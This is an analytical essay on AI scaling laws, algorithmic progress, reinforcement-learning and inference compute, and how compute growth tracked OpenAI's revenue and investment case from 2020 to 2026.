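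The case for buying compute still held under the 2022 rule, but text became much more important. The rule calls for training a model the size of GPT-3 on about 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times what OpenAI used, and a model with a trillion parameters on 21 trillion. A thousandfold increase in compute requires about 32 times as much text, compared with 6.5 times under the old rule, so a company with unlimited chips could still run short of good text.

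Many developers now deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more tokens takes more compute to reach the same loss, but it uses less compute each time someone runs it.

### Why the 2020 rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each update. Training usually ends with a long decline in the learning rate, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had scheduled the decline for runs of about 130 billion tokens, then used losses from partway through those runs. These losses were higher than in runs planned to end at that point, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. The 2026 survey gives a similar explanation, that Kaplan and colleagues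 extrapolated from early stages of training.

This turned out to be a minor cause. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, imitated the 2020 experiments with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and corrected one feature at a time. The table shows how the exponent for the best model size changed on one of their two text datasets; the results on the other were nearly the same.

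| Experiment | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 set-up | 0.84 |
| Counting the arithmetic of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning rate's decline to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model, with no decline | 0.50 |

The 2020 paper's own exponent, before its adjustment for batch size, was 0.88. The last layer turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the count understated the arithmetic by about 10 percent in the largest models Porian and colleagues trained, but by about 90 percent in the smallest. Small models therefore seemed to need much less compute than they did, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute.

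The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises gradually from zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted for 1.6 billion tokens, more than the smallest models should have trained on in total. Because these models had to train longer to finish the warm-up, small compute budgets seemed to need a lot of text, and the amount needed seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. The batches were also too large for small models, which could make only a few hundred updates before their compute ran out. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed the batch-size problem and lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73 by calculation, but that did not fix the other problems.

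Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion with very little training. They used the corrected Chinchilla equation to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in the 2020 size range, left out the embeddings as the 2020 team had done, and fitted a line. The exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original equation. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.74 without the embeddings and 0.49 with them. Leaving out the embeddings in small models could therefore produce the 2020 result even if the 2022 law was correct.

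The two groups weigh the causes differently, but both trace the error to the smallest-scale experiments. Choices that hardly matter in a large model skewed the fitted trend, and the 2020 team extrapolated it to models hundreds of times larger.

### Past the predicted breaking point

The 2020 equations contradicted each other at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so at least one of them had to fail by that point. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost 600 times as much. The estimate does not separate pre-training from later stages, but even a tenth of it would be nearly 60 times the 2020 figure. Grok 4 would also be past the point of contradiction if that point were ten times higher, which is the uncertainty Kaplan and colleagues allowed for.

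At Grok 4's compute, the 2020 compute law predicts a loss between 1.2 and 1.3, but the data law puts the lowest possible loss at about 1.4. Both predictions assume that the developer follows the 2020 rule and uses little more than a trillion tokens. Under the 2022 rule, a run of that size would use about 40 trillion tokens.

That change removes the contradiction. Under the 2020 rule, the data law's limit fell only as compute to the power −0.026, so the compute law, with its exponent of −0.050, soon crossed it. If text grows as the square root of compute, the limit falls as compute to the power −0.0475. The two lines are then almost parallel and do not cross at any feasible compute budget. The breaking point therefore came mostly from the mistaken exponent, and is no good reason to think that models of that size had learned everything that can be learned from text.

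The exponent for compute has changed too, because the later equations include a floor. According to Pearce and Song, the corrected Chinchilla equation makes the loss above the floor fall as compute to the power −0.178, so ten times the compute removes about a third of that loss and 49 times removes half. Under the 2020 law, halving the whole loss takes a million times the compute. But the floor makes up most of the loss in a large model, so starting from Chinchilla's budget, ten times the compute would lower the total by less than 3 percent, compared with 11 percent under the 2020 law.

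These figures depend on the value of the floor, which no trained model has reached. The estimate was 1.69 in DeepMind's original fit and 1.82 in the correction, for the same training runs. The floor would also be different for another collection of text.

The form of Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 equation also extrapolates less accurately than the Chinchilla formula. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested both by fitting them to runs with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and then predicting runs with other ratios. The average R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, was 0.78 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.50 for the 2020 equation. Part of the difference arose because the fitting program sometimes got stuck near its starting values.

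Loss continued to fall smoothly with more compute through GPT-3. OpenAI then forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with 10,000 times less compute, using a curve that levels off at a minimum loss. For the record-setting training runs since then, the public evidence is mainly that companies kept paying for larger runs and the models kept improving. This is weaker evidence for a scaling law, because developers changed their methods at the same time.

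### From loss to ability

If ten times the compute reduces the loss by 3 percent, whether it is worth the money depends on how much the lower loss helps users. Critics of the scaling laws object that predicting the next token is not the same as being able to do anything useful.

Chinchilla and Gopher are a good test of this because they used the same compute and differed mainly in how DeepMind allocated it. By the corrected equation, Chinchilla's loss should have been only about 1 percent lower than Gopher's. Yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU and 10.7 points higher on BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, and did worse on only four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. So small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability, at least on average. Some of the gain may have come from test questions that appeared in Chinchilla's larger training set, though Hoffmann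 and colleagues were less concerned about this for these two benchmarks than for tests of pure text prediction.

A model with a lower loss is better at predicting internet text, including the insults in it, and its own writing was not noticeably less toxic. The team had both models write 25,000 passages without a prompt and found almost no difference in toxicity.

In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters underestimated how quickly MMLU scores would rise. On average, they predicted that the best score would be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent in June 2023, but Chinchilla reached 67.6 percent in March 2022.

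Scores on individual tests can change in odd ways from one model to the next. On the American bar exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 213 points out of 400 and GPT-4 scored 298. Many people score between those two results, so the 40 percent gain raised the ranking from about the 10th percentile of human test takers to about the 90th. On the AMC 12, a high-school mathematics contest, the score doubled from 30 to 60 out of 150, but on the AMC 10, a version for younger students, it fell from 36 to 30.

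*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) argues that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on the probability that models give to the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 20 percent and the most likely wrong answer 15 percent gets the question right. A larger model might give them 30 and 35 percent. Its loss on the right answer is lower because it gives that answer a higher probability, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher has to know how probability moves among the wrong answers as models grow, which can't be worked out from the loss on the right answer.

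HumanEval avoids this difficulty because a model has to write a working program instead of choosing from a list of answers. That may be one reason OpenAI could forecast performance on it. The forecast also covered an average over many problems, and OpenAI noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale.

Claim 2, that performance improves predictably with compute, is therefore well supported if performance means loss and the laboratory keeps its methods fixed, and moderately supported for averages over many tasks. A laboratory can reasonably forecast a particular ability only if its smaller models sometimes succeed at it, and small models may entirely lack the abilities that would most change a model's value. OpenAI knew roughly what GPT-4's loss would be before it finished training the model, but it reported no forecast of the model's bar exam score.

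## What besides larger pre-training runs has driven progress

The scaling laws describe what happens when a laboratory enlarges its training runs and changes nothing else. In practice, laboratories also find better network designs, collect better text, keep training models after pre-training, and let finished models run longer on each answer. In 2018 OpenAI chose to track the compute used to train a single model because it expected that number to rise with the capability of the best models. The number becomes a worse guide to capability as more progress comes from other sources.

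### Matching old results with less compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a laboratory get the same performance from less compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured it for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Danny Hernandez had co-written *AI and compute* two years earlier, and OpenAI presented the new study as a companion piece, *AI and Efficiency*.

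They trained a series of networks from 2012 to 2019 and counted the arithmetic each one needed to match AlexNet, which had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1 percent of photographs. AlexNet went through the training photographs 90 times, at 0.77 billion pairs of one multiplication and one addition per photograph. EfficientNet, a Google network from 2019, matched it after four passes at 0.39 billion pairs:

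(90 / 4) × (0.77 / 0.39) ≈ 44.

The compute needed to match AlexNet's performance had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. The exact figure depends on how the comparison is made. AlexNet had nearly finished improving after 62 passes through its training data, and counting its compute only up to that point would reduce the gain to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also used a smoother learning-rate decline for the newer networks, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four. Progress was faster on other tasks. Three years after the 2014 translation system Seq2Seq, the transformer matched its performance with 61 times less compute.

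Hernandez and Brown then multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute from the 2018 chart by the 25-fold gain in efficiency up to that year, and estimated that "effective compute" had grown 7.5 million-fold. By this estimate, a 2012 laboratory would have needed 7.5 million times more compute to get 2018 results with 2012 methods. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 80 percent of the increase and methods for 20 percent.

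The two OpenAI researchers thought their measurement gave new methods too little credit. It covers only ways of using less compute to match what an earlier network had done, but new methods can save far more compute when they make a task possible for the first time. For example, scaling up DQN, the Atari program, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. The researchers were uncertain whether hardware or methods had contributed more to effective compute. Four months after the scaling laws came out, they concluded that a good model of AI progress must include both.

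### Methods that work better at scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each year has the same effect as multiplying a model's size and training data by a constant. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, that range corresponds to a gain of between 200-fold and 3-million-fold.

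"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" gives a central estimate that better algorithms improved models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. The compute actually used grew about a million-fold. In a separate calculation, the researchers attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in the models' predictions to compute. They were wary of the 22,000-fold estimate because their data showed no gain of even 10,000-fold between two real models.

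In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind that number. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and their gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs (the recurrent networks that came before the transformer), gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together reduced compute by only a factor of 7.9.

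The team found the missing gains when it trained networks of different sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster with compute than the LSTM's, so its advantage grew with the compute budget, from about 8 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Extending both trends to typical 2023 compute budgets gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Compute saved at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers trained by the 2020 rule | 352 times |
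| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Together | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows make up 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and both gains depend on how much compute a developer uses. A developer using only 10^16 FLOP would have gained about 20-fold from a decade of new methods, less than from better chips.

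The gains from better methods and from more compute depended on each other. A laboratory that had invented the transformer but kept its budgets small would have gained little from it, and one that had trained LSTMs with 2023 amounts of compute would have wasted nearly all of that compute.

The figure of 352 is much less certain than the general pattern. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the result depends on extrapolating by five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale as carefully as transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. Their experiments left out improvements in training data, which may be larger than everything they tested.

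Data may be the main source of the gains that researchers call algorithmic. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and a co-author compared two updates. One replaced GPT-2's model design and training with those of OLMo-2, a much newer open model. The other replaced OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens from pages popular on Reddit, with a 2025 collection that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. On what they call a naive reading, better data engineering produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024.

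### How much credit compute gets

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) give the strongest recent case for compute in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split the differences in score into four parts: training compute, methods shared by all developers, methods particular to one developer, and factors specific to each model.

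For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. By late 2024, improvements in shared methods since early 2023 had reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.5, but the compute behind the top model had grown nearly 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to keep a lead without better access to compute, which is close to claim 3.

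The 5,000-fold figure looks too high. It compares Meta's Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives 4 × 10^27, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, which Epoch AI thinks probably took slightly more compute to train than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 used as much compute as Grok 4, the increase was only about 600-fold, and compute contributed about a quarter less to the higher score. GPT-4.5 was also unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model by the study's own measure, so using it as the end point attributes more of the gain to compute than using a more efficient model would.

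Compute explained much less away from the top, accounting for 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Even after adjusting for developer and release date, a model near the bottom of the efficiency range needed 41 times more compute than one near the top to reach the same score. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold in about two years.

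Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds the data and model size fixed. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a lead author of the 2024 study, also includes better data and training after pre-training in his best guess. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly followers can catch up, using the model that reaches each level of ability with the least training compute.

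| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | methods alone, same data and model size | 1.6 times |
| Ho and colleagues | pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 2.8 times |
| Epoch AI | all training and data | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Ho puts little weight on any single estimate, including his own from 2024. That study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and he accepts that if they didn't, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. He also notes that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, a million times more efficient than GPT-2, though the two networks are not very different. Better data and the growing advantage of transformers at scale probably explain much of the gap, but he isn't sure they explain all of it.

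### Why compute and methods are hard to separate

Researchers usually work out the contribution of methods by subtraction. They measure how much performance improved, take away what more compute should have brought, and credit the rest to methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how this can fail. The usual model is

ability = methods × compute.

Suppose instead that good methods help only as far as a laboratory has the compute to use them:

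ability = (the smaller of methods and compute) × compute.

If methods stay fixed and ability equals the square of compute, doubling compute from 10 to 20 raises ability from 100 to 400. A researcher who assumed that ability equals methods times compute would divide ability by compute, see the result rise from 10 to 20, and wrongly conclude that methods had become twice as good.

Laboratories may also have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they knew their computing budgets were growing and looked for methods to suit. If budgets had stayed flat, they might have found more ways to improve small models. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so even a perfect record of past models would not show how much of the progress required growth in compute.

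Finding a better method often takes a lot of compute too. Google found EfficientNet partly through an automated search over network designs. In 2018, OpenAI counted the compute for every network tried in an earlier search of this kind. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown counted only EfficientNet's final training run, so their measure of algorithmic progress included the benefit of the search but not the compute spent on it. They listed this as a limitation of the study.

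Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, raises similar accounting problems. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the ability of Google's BERT with about 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI, but it could not have existed without BERT. A laboratory that trains a small model on text written by a larger one can report a very efficient training run, even though that run also depended on the compute used for the larger model.

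Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, which relies on press reports. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment, so a laboratory without many chips may discard its best idea. Research compute doesn't guarantee good ideas, though, and none of these studies measures how many better methods a laboratory finds for each extra chip.

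### Training on problems and thinking for longer

Since 2024, laboratories have used much more compute to train models further after pre-training. They apply reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind OpenAI's Dota 2 bots, to problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

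Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right, with one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 points. Subtracting it gives each right attempt a score of 0.75 and each wrong one a score of −0.25. Training then makes attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the problem doesn't change the model.

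Models trained this way write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. An answer with ten times as many tokens takes roughly ten times as much compute. A laboratory can therefore improve answers by using more compute either during training or when the model answers a question.

OpenAI introduced its first model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) includes two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, an exam for the best high-school mathematics students in the United States. Accuracy rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with the compute used to work on each problem in the other. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times more compute than the last. OpenAI left numbers off those axes, so outsiders can't tell how much compute the gains took.

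GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, solved 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 exams, and o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 percent, and using a trained scoring system to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent. The increase from 74 to 83 percent took 64 times the inference compute. The increase to 93 percent took about 16 times as much compute again, as well as a better way of choosing an answer.

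These results extend claim 2 to something more useful than loss, and to two other kinds of compute, inference and reinforcement learning. The 2018 analysis excluded inference. It would have included reinforcement learning, but this was such a small part of the total that even large increases barely changed it. If reinforcement learning takes 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9 percent. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, the figure was 3.75 percent. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3.

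### Limits on reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning follows laws as regular as those for pre-training. They spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The share of new problems it solved, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

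R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling on the score, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Their best method had a B of about 2. With that value, the model makes 80 percent of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 99 percent at ten times C_mid.

The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 hours of one run and used it to predict the next 50,000. The run followed the prediction closely, but the forecast extended only to twice the compute used for the fit, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

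The ceiling matters more for the compute-centric theory. Different methods had different ceilings, and past a certain point more compute could not make up for a worse method. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the network's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that did better with little compute did worse with a lot. But a larger model had a much higher ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Pre-training had given it a better starting point, so pre-training and reinforcement-learning compute work best together.

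The curve assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. A laboratory that keeps adding harder problems might keep raising the ceiling, but it would then need good problems as well as chips. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the flattening usually appears so late that most developers never reach it. Before that point, a simpler law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, fits about as well. Both laws were good at predicting mathematics scores at up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

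The release of reasoning models coincided with much faster progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since o1 appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Training compute for frontier models grew fivefold a year both before and after o1, so larger runs can't account for the difference. Reasoning may not account for all of it either, because laboratories put their best data and most of their effort into reasoning models once they saw these models did better.

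### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's models are evidence against judging progress by the size of the largest training run. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone, according to the Transformer newsletter article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

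Epoch AI illustrates the choice with rough figures. OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on training it further. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million could bring a model with only $20 million of pre-training up to the same level, saving about 90 percent of the cost of the final run. The saving depends on which benchmark a buyer cares about.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it did not have enough time, training problems or compute for experiments, because trying out methods on a larger model takes longer and costs more. Time was short because Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI used a smaller run partly because it was short of compute, so the smaller run does not show that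 compute had stopped mattering.

*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, says OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came entirely from later training. If that's right, pre-training compute did not grow across those models.

Such gains could not continue for long without larger training runs. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI mentions, it uses as much compute as pre-training after eight months. Further increases then noticeably raise total training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicts that growth in reinforcement learning compute will slow at that point to match the growth of total training compute, about fourfold a year.

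The few figures for 2026 are consistent with a return to larger training runs. GPT-6 Astra, reportedly trained with nearly 10^27 FLOP, scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, the highest score at the time. But Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 only two points behind Astra overall, and ahead of it on software engineering. At 14 points a year, that gap is less than two months of progress. Without a figure for Fable's training compute, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its training run was similar in size to Astra's or much smaller.

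### A higher score from the same model

A laboratory can also raise a model's score without any new training. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles in which a model has to work out the rules as it plays. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent after changes to the software around the model.

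The new software kept more of the model's earlier reasoning from one step to the next and managed the model's context better. A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out the same rules repeatedly. With the changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score almost tripled while it wrote only a sixth as many tokens, so neither training compute nor longer thinking explains the gain.

The result covers only the public puzzles, and OpenAI chose the example to show customers and investors how efficiently it uses its chips. The first score, 13.3 percent, was a poor measure of what the model could do, so the gain may mostly reflect how low that score was. Gains of this kind may run out once the software no longer limits the model. Even so, two models' scores are a fair comparison of the models only if the software around them was equally good.

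GPT-5.6 Sol also helped improve the software that runs it, and OpenAI says this work helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20 percent. Past spending on training therefore led to a better method, which saved compute.

### Whether the compute-centric theory can still fail

Ilya Sutskever, who in 2017 attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly, now thinks further scaling alone will not be enough. In a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024, after he had left OpenAI, he said that pre-training as researchers knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarizes his later view as three periods: an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026.

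Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion, far less than OpenAI spends on compute in a year, so he has a commercial reason to say that ideas matter more than chips. But he also argued for compute when OpenAI needed it, and both opinions may have been right at the time. GPT-5 supports his current view to the extent that new training methods did more for it than a larger pre-training run would have.

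The usual reply is that compute matters as much as before and laboratories have only changed what they use it for. tmychow argues this carefully in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, using Meta's eight Llama 3 models from 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did at least as well as that trend predicts. On this evidence, larger pre-training runs still worked, but researchers had found cheaper improvements elsewhere. That is compatible with much of what Sutskever says, since larger runs can keep improving models even if the next $100 million would achieve more elsewhere.

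Taken loosely, though, the reply makes the theory impossible to refute, so a laboratory couldn't use it to decide how many chips to buy. If compute for experiments, synthetic text, reinforcement learning and inference all counts, nearly every improvement has some extra compute behind it. Measuring better methods as "effective compute" makes this worse, because even a brilliant idea is then counted as extra compute.

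The narrow version, that the model with the largest training run will be the best, is easy to test, and it failed with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It did better over longer periods, since GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra both beat older models that used much less compute. A broader version can also be tested if its supporters say in advance which compute counts and how much improvement it should bring. Khatri and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning with a fixed method, making a prediction that could have been wrong.

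The natural measure of a whole laboratory's compute is the total it uses for research and training. GPT-5 is consistent with the theory on that measure, because OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on such compute in 2025, up from about $5 billion the year before. This is weak support, because spending has been rising at every leading laboratory while models have been improving, and the theory would look right even if the two were barely related. A laboratory that stayed ahead for years with much less total compute than its rivals would be strong evidence against the theory.

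Gundlach and colleagues suggest another test, based on what happens when growth in compute slows. If the best methods need ever more compute to be effective, limits on chips or electricity should slow progress in methods too. If better data and new ideas can continue without growth in compute, models should keep improving at close to their recent pace after the largest compute budgets level off. Judging the result will require figures that laboratories rarely publish, especially how much compute they use for research and for each finished model.

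## How compute became the case to investors, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI has published one measure of its total compute, which is the electrical power available to the computers it uses. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer since June 2024, compared that figure with OpenAI's revenue and argued that the two had grown together.

In 2019 OpenAI told Microsoft that more compute would make its systems far more powerful. By 2026 it was telling investors that more compute brings in more revenue. Scaling laws are some evidence for the earlier argument, because they predict how much better a model will get at predicting text. The later argument also depends on what customers will pay and whether a rival sells something as good for less, which scaling laws don't predict.

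### Revenue gives investors something to price

Microsoft invested again in 2021 and 2023. By late 2025 it held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, and OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Both figures come from a public letter to Sam Altman in which Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, questioned how OpenAI would pay its bills. Microsoft was still both investor and supplier, as in 2019, but OpenAI had also begun renting computers from other companies.

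When Microsoft made its first investment, OpenAI had no products to sell. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, gave later investors sales figures to judge. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Fortune (2024) calculated that investors were paying about 13 times the $11.6 billion of revenue that OpenAI projected for the following year. OpenAI beat that projection, with revenue of $13 billion in 2025. By April of that year it had raised another $40 billion in what was then the largest private funding round for any technology company, according to Neowin's *OpenAI becomes a $852 billion giant with record-breaking $122B funding round* (2026).

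### Altman's "Three Observations"

In February 2025 Altman published *Three Observations*, a short essay containing three claims about the economics of AI.

- A model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources are chiefly training compute, data and inference compute.
- The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and lower prices lead to much more use.
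- As intelligence rises in equal steps, its social and economic value grows faster than exponentially.

Altman concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

The first claim amounts to

intelligence = k × log₁₀(resources),

where k is a constant. Each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount, k. If a laboratory goes from spending $1 billion to spending $10 billion, it gains one step for an extra $9 billion. The next step of the same size costs an extra $90 billion, and the one after that $900 billion. Taken alone, this is a reason to stop spending early. The case for going on rests entirely on value rising faster than cost.

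Ordinary exponential growth in value might not be enough. If each step doubles the value but costs ten times as much, the value per dollar falls by a factor of five every time. For investment to keep paying, each step has to multiply the value by at least ten. With faster-than-exponential growth, the multiplier keeps rising and will eventually pass ten, but that could take a long time. If the multiplier starts at 2 and doubles with each step, it passes ten at the fourth step.

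| Steps taken | Spending | Value | Value per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 64 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,024 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 32,768 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2,097,152 | 2.1 |

In this example, the value per dollar falls to 6 percent of its starting level and recovers only at the sixth step, after a millionfold increase in spending. An investor would need to know how fast the multiplier rises, but Altman gave no number for it.

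He also gave no unit for intelligence. The scaling laws he cited predict loss, and a laboratory can't convert loss into intelligence without choosing a scale. This matters less than it seems to, because combining the first and third claims removes the intelligence term and leaves the claim that a tenfold increase in spending will eventually bring more than a tenfold increase in value. Anyone with figures for spending and value can check that.

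A technology can be valuable to society without earning its makers comparable revenue, though. Altman compared AI to the transistor, a discovery that spread into almost every part of the economy. He added that people don't think much about transistor companies and that the gains are "very widely distributed". That is good for the public, but the comparison is worrying for investors in AI companies.

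Altman's claim about prices has a similar drawback. If the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold in a year, a company that stops improving its models has to sell ten times as much usage to keep the same revenue. In his example, the price per token fell 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, whereas a tenfold annual fall would have come to about 20-fold over those roughly 16 months. Falling prices bring in new customers, but they also leave a laboratory little time to earn back the cost of any one model.

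### Testing compute against revenue

Friar's post of January 18, 2026 gives the figures that the essay lacks. She wrote that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute". The power available to OpenAI grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, annualized revenue (usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to over $20 billion. Power grew 9.5 times from 2023 to 2025, and revenue grew about 10 times.

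Gigawatts measure electricity, and newer chips do more arithmetic with the same amount of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The last two columns below divide annualized revenue by each measure.

| Year | Gigawatts | H100-equivalents | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
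|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | $2 billion | $10 billion | $19,400 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | $6 billion | $10 billion | $15,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | $20 billion | $10.5 billion | $11,500 |

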